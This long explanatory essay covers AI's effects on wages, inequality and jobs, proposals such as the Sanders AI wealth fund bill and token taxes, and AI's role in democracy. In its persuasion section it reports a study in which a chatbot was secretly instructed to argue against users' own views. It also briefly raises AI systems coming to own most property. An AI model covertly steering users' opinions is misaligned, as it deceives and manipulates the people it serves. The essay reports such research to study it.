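- Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can take over.
- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and are useful elsewhere too.
- Other workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it, but they benefit from using it.

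As AI becomes more productive, the wages of workers it can replace fall, because those wages have to match the falling price of AI. The wages of workers who complement AI rise faster than output, because other employers have to compete with AI companies for them. Everyone else's wages rise in line with output.

Incomes can differ widely even when AI adds little to output. Suppose the three groups are the same size and equally important in producing ordinary goods, the first two matter equally in building AI, and everyone earns 100 when AI first becomes worth using. By Jackson and Kanik's equations, if AI then becomes 41 per cent more productive, output rises by only 4 per cent, but substitutable workers earn 69, complementary workers 139 and the rest 104.

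This model has no capital, so all income goes to workers when AI suppliers compete. The labour share stays at 100 per cent, even though a third of the workforce loses nearly a third of its pay. An economy could therefore fail to achieve inclusive prosperity without any fall in the labour share.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that supplies all the AI. It keeps the price high, so AI spreads more slowly and displaces fewer people. Workers AI can replace lose less and workers whose skills complement AI gain less, but output is lower than under competition and the monopolist takes part of it as profit. Breaking up an AI monopoly could therefore raise output but leave some workers poorer, unless the government compensated them.

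Both models simplify a lot. In Jackson and Kanik's model, displaced workers always find other work at a lower wage, but real workers may spend years unemployed. The model also assumes that engineers stay indispensable however good AI gets, which is hard to reconcile with AI already writing much of the AI industry's code. If AI could build its successors without engineers, the engineers would also be substitutable.

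### The dispute over "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns. Most economists replied that the process corrects itself, as in the top row of the elasticity table. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agree with them about the past. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But they think AI and robots will make Piketty right about the future:

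1. Once machines can do all work, owners of capital will receive nearly all income.
2. Incomes will then be about as unequal as wealth. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.
3. The gap will keep widening because the rich save more and have access to better investments.

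Poorer households own little of the capital that would be most productive in an automated economy. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips or robots. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so ordinary savers can't invest in them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Small differences in returns also compound. If one family's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and another's by 7, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's quadruples in about 50 years.

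In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects mainly to the first step. He accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent, but says that reaching 100 per cent requires much stronger assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must grow for ever without its return falling below what savers demand. A shortage of land or energy would eventually lower the return. Fast progress also makes equipment obsolete. If savers want 4 per cent a year and a machine loses 10 per cent of its value annually, it has to earn 14 per cent. If better chips make it lose 30 per cent, it has to earn 34 per cent, and people will stop adding machines sooner.

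Albrecht is right that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent, but he overstates his case in saying that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Perfect substitution ties a worker's pay to the cost of a machine that could do the same job, so pay falls towards nothing only if the machine becomes very cheap.

Obsolescence also lowers the owners' share of income, a point neither side stresses, because owners must set money aside to replace worn-out or outdated machines. If they had to spend 100 of their 240 in the opening example on replacements, the total income left to divide would fall from 300 to 200, and the workers' 60 would be 30 per cent of it instead of 20.

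Albrecht's milder outcome would still be a large change. If the labour share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, output would have to double to keep average pay the same. For inclusive prosperity over the next few decades, whether the share halves matters more than whether it reaches zero.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds those premises absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own the capital, and that courts will still enforce their claims to it, even when machines outperform people at everything. If AI systems could own property, they might end up with most of it. Growiec and colleagues include a version of this outcome, in which growth speeds up but people receive a vanishing share of it.

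Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much if everyone were rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. That is a reasonable view about comfort, but it assumes that people without capital would receive something, and in these models they receive only what the owners or the government give them. He agrees that great wealth can buy political power, which is a reason to worry about inequality even if nobody is poor.

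### The evidence so far

The most detailed American figures come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through the records of ADP, a payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

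Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages rose by about 6 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. This is what one would expect if AI replaces workers in the first case and helps them in the second.

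The evidence that AI caused the gap is still weak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own figures descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation in an earlier version of the paper "flawed". One rival explanation is that higher interest rates hurt the same occupations, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

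French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. Young people looking for a first permanent job may therefore be worse off while the number of jobs hardly changes.

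The Canadian evidence is mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense, a personal finance magazine. But Bank of Canada research found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations now have more trouble finding work, although workers in those occupations lose or leave their jobs about as often as others. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, The Logic reports. The Bank's researchers don't attribute all of this to AI, and their comparison begins before the pandemic.

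Together, these findings make mass unemployment from AI by mid-2026 very unlikely and harm to new entrants plausible. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect.

Employment data so far are a much weaker guide to the long run. In Growiec and colleagues' model, an economy where AI will always be a tool and one on its way to full automation could look the same in the early years, so steady total employment is consistent with both. Weak hiring of beginners could also have delayed effects. Firms that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years, which might raise the pay of those who remain or encourage firms to automate their jobs as well.

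The job figures also leave out profits and prices. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI, and that 31 per cent of those users have already seen productivity gains. The firms expect larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, customers will get little of the benefit at first, and most of it will go to profits or to the pay of remaining employees.

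A better warning sign would be a change in how investment affects wages. Until now, capital has tended to receive a smaller share of income in countries with more capital per worker. If capital's share began to rise wherever firms invested most heavily in AI and robots, the economy would be moving toward the lower rows of the elasticity table. Another sign would be falling pay for experienced workers in exposed jobs, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues could detect within months.

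### Inequality between countries

A country's output can grow without its people becoming richer, because part of the income may go to foreigners. In the opening example, if foreigners own half the capital, national income rises from 80 to 180 while output triples. If they own all of it, national income stays at 60. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among a country's own people is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect this income.

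A few countries dominate AI chips, just as American and Chinese companies dominate frontier models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Hosting a data centre brings a country some rent, tax and construction work, but the profits go to whoever owns the chips inside.

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers who produced little, and imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up growth, because investors would no longer need the workers. Each country's relative income would then depend mostly on how much capital its people owned at the start.

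Natural resources would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres. But resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

People in poor countries could live much better even if their countries stopped catching up with rich ones. If a poor country grows by 5 per cent a year and a rich one by 2, the ratio between their incomes halves in about 24 years. If AI makes both grow by 10 per cent, the ratio stays the same, but the poor country's income doubles about every seven years.

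Economies that sell services face a more immediate risk. Suppose a foreign bank pays a call centre in the Philippines 100, then finds an AI system that does the work for 30. The Philippines loses 100 in exports, the owners of the AI and its hardware gain 30, and the bank and its customers gain 70. If one company controlled the AI, it could charge 90 and keep most of the saving. The world as a whole is better off in both cases, but the transaction does not compensate the Philippines.

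AI might instead let each call centre worker handle twice as many calls. If the centre then halved its prices and demand more than doubled, it would need more workers. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how much demand grows when prices fall, and on whether customers still want a person to answer. Indian software companies face the same uncertainty.

The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse the long narrowing of the gaps between countries. It focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where Singapore and South Korea can invest heavily in AI while some of their neighbours lack reliable electricity, internet access and trained staff. This could happen without full automation. A country that can't run today's AI tools will miss much of their benefit even if the tools replace no workers, and it may lose export contracts to competitors that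 use them.

The order in which machines take over different jobs could matter a great deal for poor countries. Growiec and colleagues point out that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work, so manual workers could gain for a time relative to office workers. A country that exports clothing might then keep its customers years longer than one that exports bookkeeping. It could use those years to save and buy its own capital, though it could save little if most of its people live on a few dollars a day.

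## Policies for sharing the gains

Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed changing taxes and ownership so that more people share the gains from AI. Their proposals differ in what people would receive, who would control it, and how easily a later government could take it away.

| Instrument | What people receive | Who controls it | How a later government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
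| Cash transfers | A regular payment | The legislature | Cut the payment, or let incomes outgrow it |
| Taxes on capital or AI use | Nothing directly, but the money can pay for the rest | The legislature and the tax office | Lower the rate or grant exemptions |
| Public wealth fund | A dividend or better public services | The fund's managers and whoever appoints them | Cut the dividend, replace the managers or spend the fund |
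| Individually owned shares | Income from shares in their own name | The owner, or a manager the owner picks | Confiscate the shares or tax them heavily |
| Personal right to computing power | Time on AI chips, to use or rent out | Whoever runs the data centre | Cut off access |

### Cash and the taxes behind it

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found gains in well-being and little effect on how much people work. No country has adopted one permanently. The trials may understate the effect a permanent income would have on work, because people whose payments will stop in two or three years have good reason to keep their jobs.

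The payment also has to keep up with the economy. Suppose everyone gets $12,000 a year in a country where the average income is $80,000. If AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, a fixed payment falls from 15 per cent of the average income to less than 6 per cent in ten years, without anyone voting to cut it. Linking the payment to total capital income would prevent this, but Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby against such a link.

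Whether a basic income reduces inequality depends on who pays for it. In Growiec and colleagues' model, chips and robots stay scarce however good AI gets, so a tax on them keeps raising money. A tax on AI software would reduce inequality at first, but its effect would shrink over time. Capital is difficult to tax because its owners can move it to another country or report their profits there.

A consumption tax is harder to escape and doesn't discourage investment. It takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they earn, but an equal payment to every household can more than make up for that. With a 20 per cent tax, a household that spends $30,000 pays $6,000 and one that spends $300,000 pays $60,000. If the government splits the money equally between them, each gets $33,000 back, and the poorer household is $27,000 better off. The tax would raise less if AI businesses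 used most of their output to build more chips and robots, because that isn't consumption.

Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal to collect the money before robots and AI chips are built. Governments would cap production of both, auction permits to build them, and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend" from the proceeds. An unlicensed data centre is harder to hide than a profit. But the ability to refuse permits would also give a government a lot of power over every AI company.

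### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. They would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund, meaning an investment fund that a government owns. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent annual payout would give every American more than $1,000:

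$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 340 million people = about $1,030 each

Most households would welcome that, but nobody could live on it. Paying everyone $20,000 a year would take $6.8 trillion annually and, at the same 5 per cent, a fund of $136 trillion, about 19 times as large. If the fund grew by 10 per cent a year after its payouts, it would take about 31 years to reach that size, and $20,000 would probably buy less by then.

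Even the first $1,000 is doubtful. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. The fund would own half of the stock, so for it to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends. That is more than the roughly $630 billion paid in 2024 by all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American firms.

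Sanders's office also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if prices halved and stayed there, the payout would eventually fall to about $515 a person, and families who had come to rely on the money would feel the loss.

Sanders's proposed tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* lists data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and models above a set level of computing power among the things the tax would cover. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the two resulting companies could not share directors.

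A company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a half stake in itself. Because of this threshold, the founders of a small AI company might choose to stay small or to start in another country. The bill's rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax would have less effect on companies that were never American. Analysts interviewed by The Center Square expect the bill to send AI work offshore and weaken American companies against their rivals.

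According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the idea is popular. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69 per cent of survey respondents supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, describes the supporters as employees, so the figure may not represent retired or unemployed people. Support might also drop once opponents point out that some of the shares would come from pension funds.

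### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites the oil funds of Alaska and Norway as precedents. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that those funds hold revenue from resources that governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. Sanders replies that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". He has a point about the training data, which came from millions of people who mostly received nothing. But investors paid for the chips, electricity and engineers, and it does not follow from his argument that the public's share should be exactly half.

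Alaska and Norway both have public oil funds, but they use the money differently. Alaska's voters created their fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Norway's government pays no dividend to individuals. Each year it spends part of its fund, about 3 per cent over time, on the ordinary budget.

A later government can cut a dividend, as happened in Alaska. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending. Sanders's bill authorises annual appropriations, so a later Congress could cut his dividend too.

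Norway's fund is better protected against a fall in share prices than Sanders's would be. It owns a small part of thousands of companies, all of them abroad, and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any of them. In 2008 it lost 23 per cent of its value, but the government did not have to cut its spending to match, because the spending rule follows the fund's expected return over many years. Sanders's fund would put everything into one industry in one country. It would do best if AI made the owners of AI companies rich while other people lost their jobs, so it would work as a kind of insurance against that outcome, but it would pay very little if the AI boom failed.

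### Proposals from the administration and the companies

President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership. In February 2025 he ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund, due within 90 days, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). DeHaven notes, however, that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. In June 2026 Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Vice President Vance said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution gives people assets before the gains arrive instead of taxing them afterwards.

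Trump's stakes would be voluntary and much smaller than the ones Sanders wants. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. That is about $176 per American, and a 5 per cent payout would give each person about $9 a year.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, presents ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory", including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The company also wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains, and it raises the possibility of a tax on automated labour, as Fortune (2026) reports.

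According to The Free Press Journal, by July OpenAI was discussing donating up to 5 per cent of its equity to the federal government, but nobody had agreed final terms. Moon (2026) writes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants all the leading AI companies to give 5 per cent. At the valuations Sanders uses, that would pay each American about $100 a year.

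Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes closer to endorsing permanent redistribution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June. He would start with measures to keep people in work, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thinks the government would probably need to provide long-term support to a large part of the workforce. It could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, though he doesn't specify rates.

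Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's framework, ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, Anthropic would let the government's existing investment accounts, which can hold only index funds, also hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise better unemployment insurance. It would turn to basic income, wealth funds and shared equity only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic also recommends that governments watch wages and labour's share of income. This matters because pay can fall a long way while nearly everyone still has a job.

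The AI companies have an interest in these policies. They would save money if a gift of 5 per cent headed off a tax of 50 per cent. *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar argument to billionaires in January, warning that if they don't support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, they will "get a bad version designed by a mob". According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Altman had privately pitched a government stake well before Sanders's bill. Anthropic would also have millions of new potential shareholders if investment accounts could hold AI stakes.

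Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. A government that owned part of OpenAI would find it harder to let the company fail. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, reads OpenAI's paper as marketing by a company preparing to go public. A wealth fund could still be a good idea, but both criticisms are good reasons for Congress to write the terms itself, including the size of the stake and whether the fund can bail a company out. Sanders's bill would ban his fund from bailing companies out.

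### A government that owns what it regulates

DeHaven's main objection to public stakes is that the government could not be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owned. It buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and may have to prosecute them. If a safety rule lowered the AI companies' value by 2 per cent, and Sanders's fund held half of their $14 trillion in stock, the fund would lose $140 billion. Each citizen would lose about $21 a year in dividends, which many people would gladly pay for safer AI. But if politicians judged the fund's managers by its value, the managers might fight the rule.

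The conflict already exists to some extent, because the federal government takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax and so gains when companies do well. Owning half of them would make the conflict several times larger. It would also make it more visible, since everyone could follow the share price daily.

The votes attached to the shares are a bigger worry than the income. Under the bill, a commission of seven would hold half of the votes in each company, enough to block anything that needs a majority. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to stop decisions that would destroy many jobs. But as a company's largest shareholder, the commission could also press it to drop its limits on domestic surveillance, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to do.

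A fund without votes would avoid this. Sanders would object that the public then loses "the ability to stand up and say no", but Congress can already forbid a dangerous product by law, after a public debate and subject to the courts. Norway caps its fund's holdings as a compromise, which leaves the fund with some influence but no control.

### Countries without frontier companies

Most governments have no company like OpenAI to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest that they tax the use of AI instead. Companies bill for language models by the token, a fragment of text. Under a 10 per cent token tax, the country where a customer lives would collect 10 cents on a $1 bill. Argentina could collect the tax even if the data centre were in Texas, and the company could not avoid it by moving the data centre.

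The tax has several practical problems:

- Only the AI company knows how many tokens a model really used, including the hidden ones it produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count, or charge a standard rate where they can't, but they accept that neither method works yet.
- A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines buys no tokens.
- A percentage tax raises less as AI gets cheaper, unless people use correspondingly more of it.
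- The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services and could do so again. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition of countries could resist better than one alone.

A more basic weakness is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An employer who replaced a clerk with an AI agent would therefore not pay the tax, even though the government would lose the clerk's income tax.

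A country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does, but poor countries have little to invest. If a country with an average income of $2,000 saved 1 per cent of its income every year and earned 10 per cent a year on the savings, after ten years it would have about $320 per person, enough to pay each person $16 a year.

### Shares and computing power in people's own names

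Under universal basic capital, everyone owns a share of the country's capital and receives the income from that share. The income grows with the capital, so a legislature doesn't have to vote to raise it. Growiec and colleagues describe one version that would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so companies would have less reason to leave.

They add that people must not be able to sell the shares, or inequality will return. In 1992, for example, Russia's government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

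If people can't sell their shares and an official casts their votes, the arrangement is much like a public fund. Owners would be more independent if they could choose who managed their shares and cast their votes. Most people would probably never choose, so the rules would have to divide their accounts among several managers. Otherwise one default manager could become as powerful as Sanders's commission.

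A right to computing power would let people use AI itself. The closest proposal from 2026, described in The President's Tech Brief, is OpenAI's idea of treating access to AI as a fundamental right. But access gives people much less than ownership would, and a company might claim to provide it by offering a free chatbot.

Suppose a country had 34 million AI chips and divided a tenth of their time equally among its 340 million people. Each person would get about 14 minutes a day on one chip. If a chip rented for $3 an hour, that time would be worth about $260 a year. Defining the allotment as a share of the country's computing power, rather than a number of minutes, would keep it from losing value as chips improved.

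Computing power could protect people's independence in a way that money doesn't, because they could use it to check the government's claims or organise against the government. But whoever ran the data centre could watch them or cut them off. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its best models for everyone within hours. A less capable open-weight model on a home computer would be safer from such a shutdown.

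Among these designs, individually owned shares with a choice of managers protect independence best. A government can cut a cash payment or a fund's dividend in an ordinary budget, as Alaska's governor did. Taking people's property is more conspicuous, and the owners can challenge it in court. Diversified shares would also be safer than shares in AI companies alone.

People who own assets can still be pressured into giving them up. In 2010 Hungary's government told people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or lose future rights to a state pension, and about 97 per cent complied. The threat worked because they depended on the state for the rest of their retirement income. People who also had wages, or other savings that the government didn't control, would have found it easier to refuse.

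## What makes a democracy resilient to AI

Savings and shares make it easier for people to refuse a government's demands, but to correct or remove their rulers, citizens also have to learn what the rulers are doing, form their own views about it, organise with people who agree, and make the government abide by the result. Hungary's voters did all of this in 2026, when they removed Viktor Orbán. A failure at any step can protect a bad government. An honest election changes little if voters never hear about their rulers' corruption, and even a well-organised majority fails if officials ignore the vote. Legal limits on the government's own AI help at every step, because people under surveillance find each one harder.

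### Learning what the government is doing

AI could help citizens check politicians, as Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy*. Comparing a minister's claims with the evidence, or with what the minister said three years ago, takes time and expertise that most people don't have. If an AI agent could do it in seconds, politicians might make fewer dubious claims. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 that uses software called Rosie to look for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament, and they publish what it finds.

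Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people. Those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, but only about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search. AI's benefit would therefore have to come from more people checking claims, not from each person learning more.

Rosie can flag a restaurant bill only because Brazil makes its legislators' expenses public. AI can't check what a government keeps secret, and it depends on reporters to discover things that no database contains. If readers switch to chatbots and newspapers lose their income, AI will have less information to work with. Page adds that each person's AI has to serve that person, but a company that controls a popular chatbot might prefer it to serve someone else.

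### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, the discussion typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

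| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but the coaching made no statistically significant difference.

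AI seems to persuade through volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and it was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

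In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21.

Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations shortly before people vote. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns experimented with AI texting in the 2026 midterms, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them.

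Other experiments also found that AI persuades people, but their results differ on how much the conversation itself adds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI changed minds, but that tailoring the message or letting people talk back did little better than a single generic message. This fits the idea that people respond more to the amount of argument than to targeting.

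### Why covert persuasion did so little

All these people had agreed to take part in a study of a few minutes, and most had little to do except read the arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

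- One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- A control group used the chatbot without the instruction.
- Another group also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a ballot proposal, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

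The tenfold gap has several causes, and the study's own figures allow a rough division between them. Many people never got the message. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points, so:

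effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07

Timing explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the effect on those reached was about 0.14. This figure is less reliable because those users may have differed from the others.

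That still leaves a gap between 0.14 and 0.36, most likely because a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repeating the remark didn't help, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it few, but were no more persuaded. Reaching only half the people, reaching them earlier and saying less each reduced the effect by a factor of two to three, which together gives roughly the tenfold difference.

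A company can't simply tell its chatbot to argue harder. Even with this restrained instruction, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A more forceful instruction would drive more of them away and be easier to discover.

The result is reassuring about a hidden instruction on one subject for eight weeks, but it is weaker evidence about a company that retrains its model to persuade or slants its answers on many subjects for years. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasiveness in experiments has not translated into influence outside them. That looks right so far, although a shift of a percentage point or two would be hard to detect in election results and could still decide a close election. In 2000, the presidential vote in Florida was decided by 537 ballots.

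The longer-term danger is that voters will start asking chatbots whom to support, which would give chatbots a ready opportunity to persuade them. In late September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If voters do come to rely on chatbots in this way, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for could gain power, even if every party has equal access to the models.

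### Deliberation with AI

People also form their views by hearing from others who disagree, which is difficult to organise for more than a few dozen at a time. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes for each question:

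1. Four or five people each write down their opinion.
2. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how strongly each person would endorse them.
3. The participants rank four of the statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The language model writes four new statements that take account of the criticisms.
5. The participants rank these too, and choose between the best new statement and the earlier winner.

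The experiment involved 5,734 people in Britain (Sharoff, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026). More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The groups also ended less divided than they began. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted. That could protect people whom a majority would otherwise ignore, but it could also misreport what the group thinks.

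*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a deeper objection from the philosopher Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. A system that searches for statements everyone can accept may find vague ones. For example, people who disagree about a wealth tax can all endorse the sentence "taxes should be fair", but a government learns nothing new from it.

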